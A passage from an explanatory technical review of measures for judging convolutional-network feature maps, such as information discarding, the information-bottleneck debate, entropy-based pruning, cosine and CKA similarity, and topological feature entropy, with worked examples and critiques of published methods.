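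Chen and colleagues noticed a case where purity was misleading. ResNet18's purity rose from 0.887 at epoch 50 to 0.946 at epoch 100, but for some images, heat maps of the regions behind its decisions got worse. By epoch 100, the heat maps highlighted the edge of a car and the background behind a deer. Chen and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the network had adapted too closely to its training images.

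### Information that a layer discards

Purity describes which channels respond but doesn't measure how much of the image they preserve. *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measures this by finding how much noise can be added to each pixel before a layer's output changes too much.

They add random noise to the image, with a separate standard deviation σᵢ for each pixel i. They then make the noise as large as possible while holding the average change in the layer's output at a fixed level. The information discarded from a pixel is the entropy of its noise,

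Hᵢ = log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe),

and the layer's score is the sum over all n pixels. In practice, they find the σᵢ by minimising

(1/δ²) × (average of ‖f′ - f‖²) - λ(H₁ + ... + Hₙ),

where f is the layer's output for the original image, f′ is its output for the noisy one, δ² measures how sensitive the layer is to a tiny amount of equal noise in every pixel, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

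For example, suppose a layer computes 4x₁ + x₂ from two pixels. The solution lets each pixel cause half of the permitted change, so x₂ can have four times as much noise as x₁. The entropy of x₂ is therefore higher by log₂ 4, or 2 bits, because the layer depends less on x₂ than on x₁.

Ma and colleagues tested the score by dividing one layer's weights by 4 and multiplying the next layer's by 4. Their score did not change, whereas the results of several popular methods for highlighting important pixels changed in size. Dividing by δ² keeps the score constant because a layer's sensitivity shrinks along with its output. But it only cancels a factor that applies to the whole layer. Suppose one unit outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂, so both pixels tolerate equal noise. Multiplying the first unit by 4, and compensating in the next layer, cuts the relative noise allowed for x₁ to a quarter, even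 though the network works as before.

Concentration, a measure derived from the pixel scores, is the average discarding in the background minus the average discarding within the object. Networks with higher concentration usually had higher accuracy. The measure assumes that the background is irrelevant, so it would penalise units that recognise aeroplanes by the sky, like those Xu and colleagues found. The pixel scores also located birds better than standard heat-map methods. For ResNet50, they recovered 49% of the pixels in the birds' bounding boxes, compared with 37% for the best alternative.

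The total amount of discarding is harder to interpret as a measure of quality. Deeper networks usually discarded more, and so did networks that Ma and colleagues deliberately damaged by inserting a poorly designed block in the first version of the paper, *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (2019). An AlexNet trained to imitate a larger network (knowledge distillation) discarded less than an ordinary AlexNet, and a pruned VGG16 discarded less than the original. A layer that always outputs zero discards everything. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) later used the pixel scores to define the "knowledge points" that a network encodes.

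A layer can also ignore a pixel without losing the information in it, for example when the pixel lies in the middle of a white wall and its neighbours reveal its colour. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reconstruct the image from the layer's output and measured the entropy of the reconstruction, which they call reconstruction uncertainty. The two measures can also disagree in the other direction, as when a layer outputs only the sum of all pixels. Such a layer uses every pixel, but the sum is not enough to recover any single one.

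### Why mutual information depends on bins or noise

Ma and colleagues took inspiration from information-bottleneck theory, which considers all images together. Its central quantity is mutual information,

I(X; T) = H(T) - H(T | X),

where X is the image and T is the layer's output. H(T | X) is how uncertain the output remains for someone who already knows the image. In an ordinary trained network, the same image always gives the same output, so this term is zero once the outputs are in bins, and the mutual information is just H(T).

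Without bins, the result is useless as a score. If the images vary continuously, the mutual information is generally infinite. If they come from a finite dataset and each gives a different output, it is the logarithm of the number of images, no matter what the network has learned. Four images are enough to show how bins change this:

| Stage of training | Outputs for the four images | Bins of width 0.25 | Bins of width 0.01 |
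|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.90 | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Late | 0.10, 0.12, 0.88, 0.90 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With wide bins, the layer appears to lose information during training. With narrow bins, all four images remain distinguishable and nothing changes.

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that training has two phases. A layer first gains information about the input and the label, then loses information about the input. Many researchers thought the second phase, called compression, explained why networks perform well on new data.

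Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. The original network used tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from -1 to 1, and the mutual information was calculated by dividing that range into 30 bins. With this setup, they saw the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins, the compression phase disappeared from all the ReLU layers.

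They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies its input by a weight. When the weight is small, tanh outputs cluster around 0 and fill few bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the entropy rises. When the weight is very large, almost every output is close to -1 or 1, which leaves two equally full bins and an entropy of 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading into new bins as the weight grows.

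Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks performed well on new data without compressing, while others compressed but did not perform well. Compression still occurred when they trained networks without the random sampling of training images that was supposed to cause it.

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues made mutual information finite by adding random noise to every unit during both training and measurement. A convolutional network made 50 errors on MNIST without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1 and 2,200 with a level of 0.5. In some of their noisy networks, information about the input fell during training because outputs for images of the same class moved closer together until the noise made them hard to tell apart.

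Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned measure responds to the same clustering in ordinary networks. So the apparent compression reflected a real change in the outputs, but not a loss of information. Later work on both sides of the dispute largely accepts this interpretation. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, describes clustering in networks where compression is impossible. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which responds to the critics, also treats binning as a measure of clustering.

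The remaining disagreement is over how often compression occurs. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used bins that adapt to a layer's activity and found compression in ReLU networks too. Saxe and colleagues instead set their ReLU bins once, from the largest activation in all of training. With fixed bins, growing activations raise the entropy by themselves, which could hide clustering.

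Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen confirmed in *Information Bottleneck* (2021) that different bins can lead to opposite conclusions. They then avoided choosing bins by studying quantised networks, whose activations take only a limited set of values, so the mutual information can be computed exactly. The output layer had both a fitting phase and a compression phase. Larger networks with many units per layer did not compress even at low precision, because their outputs still differed for every input.

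*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) tested whether binned information predicts performance on new data, using 216 small networks, none of them convolutional, with ten bins per unit. Binned measures predicted performance less well when training explicitly encouraged compression. They worked better when combined with a measure of how much information the weights retain about the training data.

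### An estimate without bins

Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory*, estimated entropy from the similarities between images instead. For a batch of n images, they compare a unit's maps for every pair of images and compute the similarity exp(-d²/2w²), where d is the distance between the maps and w is an adjustable width. They arrange the similarities in an n × n table, divide it by n and calculate its eigenvalues, λ₁, ..., λₙ. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities. The matrix-based Rényi entropy is

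S = log₂(λ₁^α + ... + λₙ^α) / (1 - α).

Yu and colleagues set α to 1.01, which makes the result close to that of Shannon's formula. For two images whose maps have similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 - s)/2. Identical maps give 0 bits, maps with similarity 0.5 give about 0.81 bits, and completely different maps give 1 bit. The width w acts much like the bins, because it determines how far apart two maps must be to count as different.

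To treat several units as a group, they multiply the units' tables entry by entry and scale the result. The mutual information between the images and the group is then

I = S(images) + S(maps) - S(images and maps together).

Their main finding was that a few units capture all the available information. On a set of fruit photographs, 6 units in the first layer, 12 in the second and 16 in the third were enough to reach the maximum of 4.73 bits, the entropy of the images. Adding units improved accuracy at first, but eventually stopped helping and could reduce it.

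The estimator would tend to produce this result even if the units had learned nothing and their maps were random numbers. Similarities lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying many of them gives numbers near 0. If two images have a similarity of 0.8 in each of 16 maps, their combined similarity is 0.03. Once the combined similarity of every pair of images is close to 0, S(maps) and S(images and maps together) are both at their maximum of log₂ n and cancel, which leaves I equal to S(images). Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem for VGG16, where some layers have 512 units, but it could also affect much smaller layers.

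Yu and colleagues' comparison of pairs is less vulnerable because it multiplies fewer tables. They add the information that each of two units provides separately, then subtract the information that the pair provides together. The result is positive if the units mostly repeat each other (redundancy) and negative if they reveal more in combination (synergy). The average was always positive, but it fell relative to the total information as units were added. Yu and colleagues suggest that this relative decline is one reason wider networks were more accurate.

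They also attribute much of the dispute over compression to the estimators rather than to the choice between tanh and ReLU. They propose checking every estimator against the known law that a layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer before it. Their own estimator mostly passed. The check is a useful minimum requirement, but an estimator that gave every layer the maximum value would also pass.

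### Pruning by entropy

The usual argument for pruning by entropy is that a unit whose output hardly varies provides little information. Tang, Hu and Shi (2023) apply this argument to a filter's weights rather than its feature maps, so their method needs no images. They justify this with experiments in which the entropy of a feature map correlated with the entropy of its filter. That correlation supports using the weights in place of the maps, but it isn't evidence that low-entropy units are dispensable.

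Pruning by entropy, like pruning by APoZ, risks removing specialised units. Suppose a unit responds to every image of one ImageNet class and to nothing else. If we record only whether it responds, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.999 and the entropy is 0.011 bits, barely more than the 0 bits of a dead unit. A unit that responds to a random half of the images has an entropy of 1 bit, so pruning by entropy would keep it and delete the class detector. Such pruning would also keep two identical units if their entropy was high.

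Yu and colleagues suggest a score that takes the labels into account,

I(X; T) - β I(T; Y),

where X is the image, T is one unit's output, Y is the label and β is 2 in their example. Units with low values are the ones to keep. The class detector's 0.011 bits are all information about the label, so it scores 0.011 - 0.022 = -0.011. The dead unit scores 0. The random unit scores 1, because its output is unrelated to the label. This puts the three in a sensible order, though it still scores units one at a time and so doesn't detect duplicates.

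Yu and colleagues computed the score for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. They judged about 55% of the units to be less important, which would leave about 230. A second method in the same paper adds units one by one and stops when the next unit is no more useful for predicting the label than a shuffled copy of it. This method selected only 21 units from the same layer, which they considered probably too few.

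Neither number measures how many units the network can lose. Testing that requires removing the units and, before any retraining, comparing the damage with that from removing the same number at random. Retraining can hide the difference, as it did in Asiaee's experiment.

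## Comparing feature maps with each other, with a reference model and with training stages

An entropy score that treats units one at a time cannot detect duplicates. Finding them requires comparing maps directly, and researchers most often do this with cosine similarity. If a₁, ..., aₙ are the activations in one map and b₁, ..., bₙ are those at the same positions in another, then

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + ... + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

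where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + ... + aₙ²) is the length of a. The result is 1 if the maps are proportional. After ReLU, activations are never negative, so the lowest possible result is 0. A dead map has a length of zero, which leaves its cosine undefined.

The edge filter from the first section produced the map 3, 0, 2, 0. Doubling its weights gives 6, 0, 4, 0, and the cosine between the two maps is 26 / (√13 × √52) = 1. Rescaling a unit leaves the cosine unchanged but changes the mean squared error. A filter with the opposite weights would detect the bar's right edge and give 0, 3, 0, 2. Its cosine with the original map is 0 because the two are never active in the same place.

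### Position, centring and the number of images

Two maps can show the same thing and still have a cosine of 0. Suppose a map contains a vertical line one pixel wide. If the line moves one column to the right, the old and new maps have no active position in common, so their cosine is 0. One remedy is pooling, which replaces each map, or each block of a map, with a summary such as its average. The two line maps have the same average. But the left-edge and right-edge maps above also have the same average as each other (1.25), so pooling can hide real differences.

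High cosine values can be just as misleading. Two large maps of independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, have a cosine of about 0.75 even though they are unrelated, because the average product of two such numbers is 1/4, the average square is 1/3, and (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75. Subtracting each map's mean first (centring) lowers the expected value to 0. The centred cosine is the Pearson correlation.

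How high the uncentred cosine is by chance depends on how the activations are distributed.

| Two large, independent maps | Expected cosine | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Ones at a random 10% of positions, zeros elsewhere | 0.10 | 0 |
| Bell-curve noise around zero, negatives set to zero | 0.32 | 0 |
| Uniform values from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Ones at a random 90% of positions, zeros elsewhere | 0.90 | 0 |

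A cosine of 0.6 would be unusually high for two maps of the first kind but below chance for two of the last kind. Centring doesn't solve the problem of the shifted line, and on a 4 × 4 map it lowers the similarity from 0 to -0.33.

With more than one image, the order of the calculation matters too. Suppose two units both give the map 10, 0 for one image. For a second image, one unit gives 1, 0 and the other gives 0, 1. The cosines for the two images are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Joining each unit's maps into one long list before taking the cosine gives 0.99, because the first image's much larger activations dominate the result.

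### When similar units are redundant

Several pruning methods, including the one in *A Pruning Method Based on Feature Map Similarity Score*, identify similar maps. If unit B's maps are always k times unit A's, an engineer can delete B without changing the network's output by adding kw₂ to A's weight in the next layer. This works because that layer's weighted sum, w₁A + w₂B, equals (w₁ + kw₂)A.

If the maps are only nearly proportional, the next layer may depend on the small difference between them. For example:

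| Image | Unit A | Unit B | A - B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Remote control | 9 | 10 | -1 |
| Meadow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two units have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.98, but a unit in the next layer that gives them weights of 1 and -1 could separate laptops from remote controls. Merging the two units would remove that distinction.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found a real case much like this in VGG16. They grouped the units of a late layer by how similar their activations were over sets of reference images, then examined four units that all responded to buttons or keys. To find out how the network used these units, they traced a class's score back through the layers, dividing it among units in proportion to their contributions. A unit that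 contributed 3 of a total of 4 would get three-quarters of the score.

For a picture of a remote control, the two units that responded to round buttons supported the correct class, and one that responded to keyboard keys counted against it. For a laptop, the pattern was almost reversed. The fourth unit mattered little for either class but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards. Similarity is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist units for removal, but someone still has to check how removing them changes the output.

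### Reusing answers for similar images

Cosine similarity can also compare two images by comparing the feature maps that one network produces for them. In *Accelerating Image Classification using Feature Map Similarity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Park and Kim (2018) used this to save computation on small devices. If a new image resembles earlier ones, the device can reuse their label and skip the remaining layers.

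One caching method reduces each feature map to its mean and standard deviation, so a layer of 256 units gives a list of 512 numbers. A cache stores the average list for each class. A new image gets the label of the class with the most similar list if the distance between the two lists (1 minus the cosine) is below a threshold set by the average distance recorded while filling the cache. Otherwise, the network continues processing the image as usual.

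Rescaling does affect this comparison, because each list combines many units. Multiplying one unit's activations by 100 would make its two numbers dominate every cosine.

Park and Kim tested six networks on ten classes of photographs, using 100 images per class to fill the cache and another 100 to test it. When placed after AlexNet's first convolutional layer, the cache returned an answer for 73% of the test images, and 41% of those answers were right. After the fifth layer, it returned an answer for 45%, and 78% were right. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so similar maps do carry information about the class. However, the threshold was a poor filter, because in the fifth layer it removed correct answers for 36% of the images and wrong answers for only 19%.

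Cached answers took 74.5% of the usual time at points in the networks where about 70% of them were right, and 93.9% where about 90% were right. These times cover only the images that the cache could answer. If the cache answers 45% of images in 74.5% of the usual time and the rest take the full time, the average is 88.5% of the usual time, before counting the time spent on unsuccessful searches.

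### Matching units across networks

Comparing two networks is harder because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Swapping units 5 and 12, together with the weights that the next layer applies to them, leaves a network's output unchanged. Unit 5 in one network therefore doesn't generally correspond to unit 5 in another.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four close copies of AlexNet on ImageNet from different random initial weights, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then correlated each unit's activations with those of every unit in the same layer of another network, over all validation images and positions, and recorded the best match.

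| Convolutional layer | Number of units | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In these figures, several units can share a partner. When each unit needed its own partner, some matches became much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces and another five, which would leave one unit without a counterpart.

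Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so they repeated the matching with mutual information. In the first layer, seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty for using many of them. An average of 4.7 units was enough for a good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. This suggests that the early layers contain much of the same information but divide it differently among units. In the three later layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty. They could not tell whether the networks had learned different things there or the fitting procedure had failed.

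### Comparing whole layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether images that have similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in another, without matching units between the layers. In the simplest version, linear CKA, a researcher takes n images and makes an n × n table for each layer. The entry for images i and j is the dot product of the layer's activations for those two images. The researcher then centres the rows and columns of each table and takes the cosine between the two tables.

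Here are three small networks, each with a layer of two units:

| Network | Units | Cow | Car | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | animal, vehicle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | vehicle, animal | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | wheels, no wheels | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Networks A and B are identical apart from the order of their units. Comparing them unit by unit gives a cosine of 0, but their CKA is 1. Network C groups the boat with the cow instead of the car, and its CKA with A is 0.25. Multiplying a whole layer by one constant doesn't change CKA, but rescaling its units by different factors does, because the units with the largest activations then dominate the dot products.

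A device may compress a network's intermediate features before sending them to a server. In *Compressed Feature Quality Assessment*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested CKA, cosine similarity and mean squared error as ways to estimate how much damage this does without running the rest of the network. They compressed 300 sets of features from DINOv2, an image transformer, to ten different degrees with four methods, then measured the effect on classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and depth estimation.

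For each original, they calculated how well the similarity measures ranked the ten compressed versions by damage. With two conventional video compressors, the three measures performed almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.87–0.91 for classification and depth, and 0.52–0.67 for segmentation. Cosine and squared error must give the same ranking whenever compression leaves the vector's length unchanged, because the squared distance between two vectors of equal length is 2‖a‖²(1 - cos).

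The measures differed more when neural networks did the compression. In this table, 1 means that greater similarity always went with less damage.

| Neural compressor | Task | Squared error | Cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all three tasks | Classification | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Trained on all three tasks | Segmentation | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Trained on all three tasks | Depth | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
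| Trained on one task | Classification | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Trained on one task | Segmentation | -0.32 | -0.17 | -0.22 |
| Trained on one task | Depth | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Cosine was the best of the three overall, but for segmentation all of them were useless or worse. The test was also relatively easy because it compared features with damaged copies of themselves that kept every unit in its original place. These results give little reason to trust any of these measures to judge one network by its resemblance to another.

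### Labels as a reference

A research group working on self-driving cars has tried to score feature maps against an outside standard. In Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), *Unveiling the Black Box*, the standard is a description of the scene. The network under study, BEVFormer, combines images from six cameras into a view from above (a bird's-eye view) and locates the objects in it. The Similarity Score works as follows:

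1. Turn the human labels for a scene into sentences, and use a language model to encode them as a list of 768 numbers, r.
2. Train a second network to compress BEVFormer's maps into 768 numbers, f, from which it can reconstruct the maps.
3. Continue training this network, now also minimising 1 - cos(f, r).
4. Report cos(f, r) as the score.

The group trained eight designs of BEVFormer, saved each at eight stages of training, and correlated the score with detection accuracy across those stages. They did this for both camera and bird's-eye-view features, with two language models and two measures of accuracy. The paper's headline correlation is 0.9387. The average over all the combinations is about 0.89, and the lowest is 0.37.

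Even a correlation of 0.94 is less impressive than it sounds, because any quantity that rises steadily during training will correlate with accuracy. The group's next paper lists one of the accuracy measures, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), for the same eight designs at eight stages. In those figures, the stage number alone correlates with the NDS at 0.97 on average. The Similarity Score's average correlation with the NDS was between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the features and the language model. To be useful, the score would have to predict something that the number of epochs doesn't, such as which of two equally trained designs is better.

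Step 3 is another weakness, because it trains the encoder to raise the same score that is then reported. For the bird's-eye-view features, the average score was 0.99996 with GPT-2, one of the language models. If GPT-2 encodes all scene descriptions almost identically, an encoder could get such a score by giving the same output for every map. Comparing each map with the description of a different scene would reveal this.

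### A stronger model as a reference

The next paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Decoupled Functional Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Models via Feature Map Quality Scoring*, uses the best of the 64 saved models as the standard. Its Feature Map Quality Score is

FMQS = 0.8 × (model's NDS / best model's NDS) + 0.2 × s,

where s is the similarity between a map and the best model's map of the same scene. Here "map" means all of a module's channels together. To get s, Zhang and colleagues average two kinds of cosine. One compares each channel with the same-numbered channel of the best model. The other compares the activations of all channels at each position, and rescaling individual units can change it.

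The first term is the same for every map that a model produces, and it accounts for most of the score. The best model has an NDS of 0.60 and the worst 0.22. If the worst model produced a map identical to the best model's, the map's FMQS would be only 0.49. A model with an NDS of 0.59 would get 0.79 for a map with no similarity to the best model's. The FMQS therefore mainly measures the whole model, although the group intended it to evaluate modules independently.

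They then trained another network to predict the FMQS from the maps. Its average error was about 0.05 for the camera features and 0.06 for the bird's-eye-view features. Since most of the score depends on which model produced a map, the network could do well just by recognising the model.

Finally, they added 1 minus the predicted FMQS to BEVFormer's training objective, to favour maps with high predicted scores. The NDS improved in all eight designs, by 0.70% to 7.36%, with an average of 3.89%. Scoring only the camera features gave an average improvement of 3.73%, and in five of the eight designs it worked better than scoring both kinds. The improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence that the FMQS measures quality, because extra training objectives of other kinds had already improved similar networks. The comparison needs a control, such as the same procedure with the scores shuffled between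 maps.

Resemblance to a strong model is informative mainly when it is nearly perfect. If every map in a layer is identical to the strong model's and the later layers are the same, the output must be the same too. A low similarity is only weak evidence that a network is worse. Li and colleagues' networks were equally accurate, yet 92% of the units in the fourth layer of one had no close counterpart in another. The FMQS formulas also don't match units before comparing them, so a perfect copy of the best model with its channels renumbered could score much lower on similarity. Matching the units first, or using CKA, would fix this, but a good network that had learned different features would still get a low score.

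### Training stages as a reference

The group's first score, the Feature Map Convergence Score (FMCS), comes from *Feature Map Convergence Evaluation for Functional Module*. It rates feature maps against stages of the network's own training, from 1 for an early stage to 10 for the point at which training levels off.

Zhang and colleagues find these stages from the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. They smooth the loss curve and average the size of its recent changes from one epoch to the next. They consider training finished when this average falls below a threshold of 0.0001 for datasets with ten classes and 0.001 for one with 100. They then divide the fall in the logarithm of the loss into ten equal parts, one for each stage. If the loss falls from 1 to 0.001, for example, it roughly halves in each stage, reaching about 0.5 at the end of the first and about 0.25 at the end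 of the second.

The network's weights at the end of each stage form a checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues ran all the training images through each of the ten checkpoints and labelled every resulting set of maps with its stage. They trained a small convolutional network on three-quarters of these sets to predict the stage, and tested it on the rest. Random guessing would be 10% accurate.

| Images | Network | Epochs of the ten checkpoints | Accuracy |
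|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-50 | 7, 13, 20, 29, 40, 50, 60, 65, 70, 74 | 99.9% |
| MNIST | ShuffleNet V2 | 7, 12, 18, 25, 33, 43, 54, 65, 71, 76 | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 11, 19, 29, 42, 59, 80, 93, 98, 104, 109 | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ShuffleNet V2 | 11, 20, 30, 45, 65, 83, 95, 101, 107, 113 | 92.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 10, 18, 26, 36, 48, 61, 76, 94, 114, 145 | 99.9% |
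| Mini-ImageNet | ShuffleNet V2 | 9, 15, 23, 35, 50, 70, 94, 124, 161, 215 | 99.9% |

These results show that a classifier can tell the checkpoints apart, which is much easier than judging quality. The training and test maps come from the same ten sets of weights, and each set can produce maps with small, consistent differences from the others. For example, unit 7 might have an average activation of 1.31 at epoch 65 and 1.36 at epoch 70. A classifier could combine many of these differences across 2,048 units to identify the epoch, even if the maps were equally useful at both. On MNIST, the classifier almost never confused epochs 65, 70 and 74.

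A better test would use a second training run that starts from different random weights. If the original classifier gave higher scores to later checkpoints from the second run, it would have learned something general about how maps change during training. If its accuracy fell to about 10%, it had probably learned to recognise the original checkpoints. But accuracy could also fall because the second network's units would be in a different order, and the classifier relies on each channel being in a fixed place. Training the classifier on many runs and testing it on others should make it less dependent on the order.

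Testing on new epochs from the original run would avoid the ordering problem. On MNIST, for example, maps from epoch 55 should score between those from epochs 50 and 60. The score would still measure progress through training, which is not the same as quality. Zhang and colleagues explicitly set aside overfitting, so an overfitted network whose training loss keeps falling could get the maximum score of 10.

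### Human gaze as a reference

Rahman, Hollitt and Zhang (2018), in *Feature Map Quality Score Estimation Through Regression*, judged feature maps by where people look in an image, a standard that doesn't depend on any network's training. They used the AUC, which here is the probability that a random position people looked at has a higher value in the map than a random position they didn't look at. For example, if a map has values of 0.9 and 0.4 at two positions people looked at, and 0.5 and 0.1 at two they didn't, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Rescaling the map's values doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same.

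*Visual attention strategies for target object detection* (Rahman, 2021) trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate a map's AUC from inputs including its geometrical and statistical properties. This avoids recording people's gaze for every new image. Combining a few maps based on these estimates predicted gaze better than combining all of them.

This makes sense for predicting gaze, but the AUC could be a poor guide to what an image classifier needs. Xu and colleagues found units that responded to the sky around aeroplanes and helped to identify the class. These units would probably get low scores, because people tend to look at the aeroplane.

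## Computing topological feature entropy for a unit

Zhao and Zhang presented feature entropy at ICLR 2022. They wanted a score that reflects a map's spatial pattern, which histogram entropy ignores. They reason that images of one class share features in related positions, such as a partridge's head above its body, so a unit that has learned those features should produce a similar pattern for every image of a partridge.

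Feature entropy measures how much one number, a feature map's birth time, varies across images of a class. The birth time is the point at which a graph built from the map first contains a hole.

### Graphs, cliques and holes

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of them. A clique is a group of vertices with an edge between every pair. Three vertices in a triangle form a clique, but four vertices in a square do not, because no edge joins the opposite corners.

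The clique complex is the shape made by filling in every clique. A triangle becomes a solid surface, and four fully connected vertices become a solid tetrahedron. A hole is a loop of edges that stays open after the filling. The smallest hole is a square, as Curto, Giusti and Itskov (2015) explain in *Clique topology of real symmetric matrices*.

The first Betti number is the number of independent holes, which means that no hole in the count is a combination of the others. For a graph with E edges, V vertices and C separate pieces, it is

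β₁ = (E - V + C) - r.

The part in brackets is the number of independent loops before any triangles are filled, and r is the number of those loops that the filled triangles close. A square has 4 - 4 + 1 = 1 loop and no triangles, so β₁ is 1. Adding one diagonal gives 5 - 4 + 1 = 2 loops but also splits the square into two triangles, which close both loops, so β₁ is 0.

For larger graphs, a computer can find r from a matrix with one row per edge and one column per triangle. Each column has a 1 in the rows of its triangle's three edges and a 0 elsewhere. r is the rank of this matrix in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

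### From a feature map to a birth time

Zhao and Zhang treat an m × m map as a table of connections between m vertices. An activation in row i and column j becomes an edge between vertices i and j, and the activation's size determines when that edge enters the graph. The map has to be square, so they first resize all images to 224 × 224 pixels.

The paper's example has its four largest activations at row 1, column 2; row 4, column 3; row 2, column 4; and row 3, column 1. The values below and the fifth activation are added for illustration.

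```
0  9  0  5
0  0  0  7
6  0  0  0
0  0  8  0
```

The activations enter from largest to smallest:

| Step | Activation | Edge | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1-2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4-3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 2-4 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3-1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1-4 | 0 |

At step 4, the edges form the loop 1-2-4-3-1. No edge joins vertices 1 and 4 or vertices 2 and 3, so the loop is a hole and the birth time is 4. The edge added at step 5 closes the hole, but the birth time is the step at which a hole first appears, so a program can stop at step 4.

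A map with fewer than four positive activations, including a dead map, has no birth time. A hole needs at least four edges, and the zeros can't supply the missing ones. They all enter at once after the positive activations, which connects every pair of vertices and leaves no holes.

An edge has no direction, but a feature map usually has different values at row 2, column 7 and at row 7, column 2. Zhao and Zhang symmetrise the map by drawing the edge 2-7 as soon as either activation enters. Activations on the diagonal add no edge because they would join a vertex to itself.

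An implementation must count either activations or edges. Suppose the map above also had an activation of 8.5 at row 2, column 1. The formulas in the ICLR paper rank all the activations, so this one would take up a step without adding a new edge, and the birth time would be 5. An earlier version, *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units* (Zhao and Zhang, 2021), takes the larger of each pair of mirrored activations before counting edges, so the birth time would stay at 4. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) also describes the method as counting edges. The 2021 paper also treats any birth time above 50 as missing. These choices can change the entropy, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

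### From birth times to feature entropy

To score a unit for one class, Zhao and Zhang sample 100 training images of that class and find the birth time of the unit's map for each image. They then apply Shannon's formula to the share of images with each birth time. The 512 units in VGG16's last convolutional layer have up to 51,200 birth times per class.

Suppose that ten images give birth times of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the feature entropy is

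-(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.09 nats.

The feature entropy of a unit with ten birth times ranges from 0, when they are all the same, to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when they are all different. Lower values are better.

The entropy depends only on whether birth times are equal, not on how close they are. A unit with five birth times of 4 and five of 5 gets 0.69, and so does a unit with five of 4 and five of 40. This fits poorly with Zhao and Zhang's reasoning that a good unit's birth times should be close together. The standard deviation would distinguish the two units.

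Different patterns can also have the same birth time. Many arrangements of bright positions first form a hole at step 4, and a unit that produced a different one for every image would still get a perfect score of 0.

*Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, covers both feature entropy and persistent entropy. The two are easy to confuse, but persistent entropy describes how long the holes in a single object last as edges are added, while feature entropy describes how one number varies across many images.

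### Why rescaling has no effect

The birth time depends only on the order of the activations, so rescaling a unit cannot change any birth time or the entropy. Doubling every value in the example gives 18, 16, 14, 12 and 10, but the same edges enter at the same steps and the hole still appears at step 4.

The same holds for any transformation that preserves the order, such as taking the square root of every activation. Zhao and Zhang took this property from clique topology, a method that Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*. Neuroscientists often know only that a recorded signal rises with the underlying brain activity, so Giusti and colleagues wanted a method that uses just the order.

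The disadvantage is that a small change can have a large effect if it alters the order. In the example, raising the activation of 5 to 6.5 moves the edge 1-4 ahead of 3-1. The first triangle, 1-2-4, is then complete at step 4 and the second, 1-3-4, at step 5. No hole ever appears, so the map no longer has a birth time, where before it had one of 4.

### Why position matters

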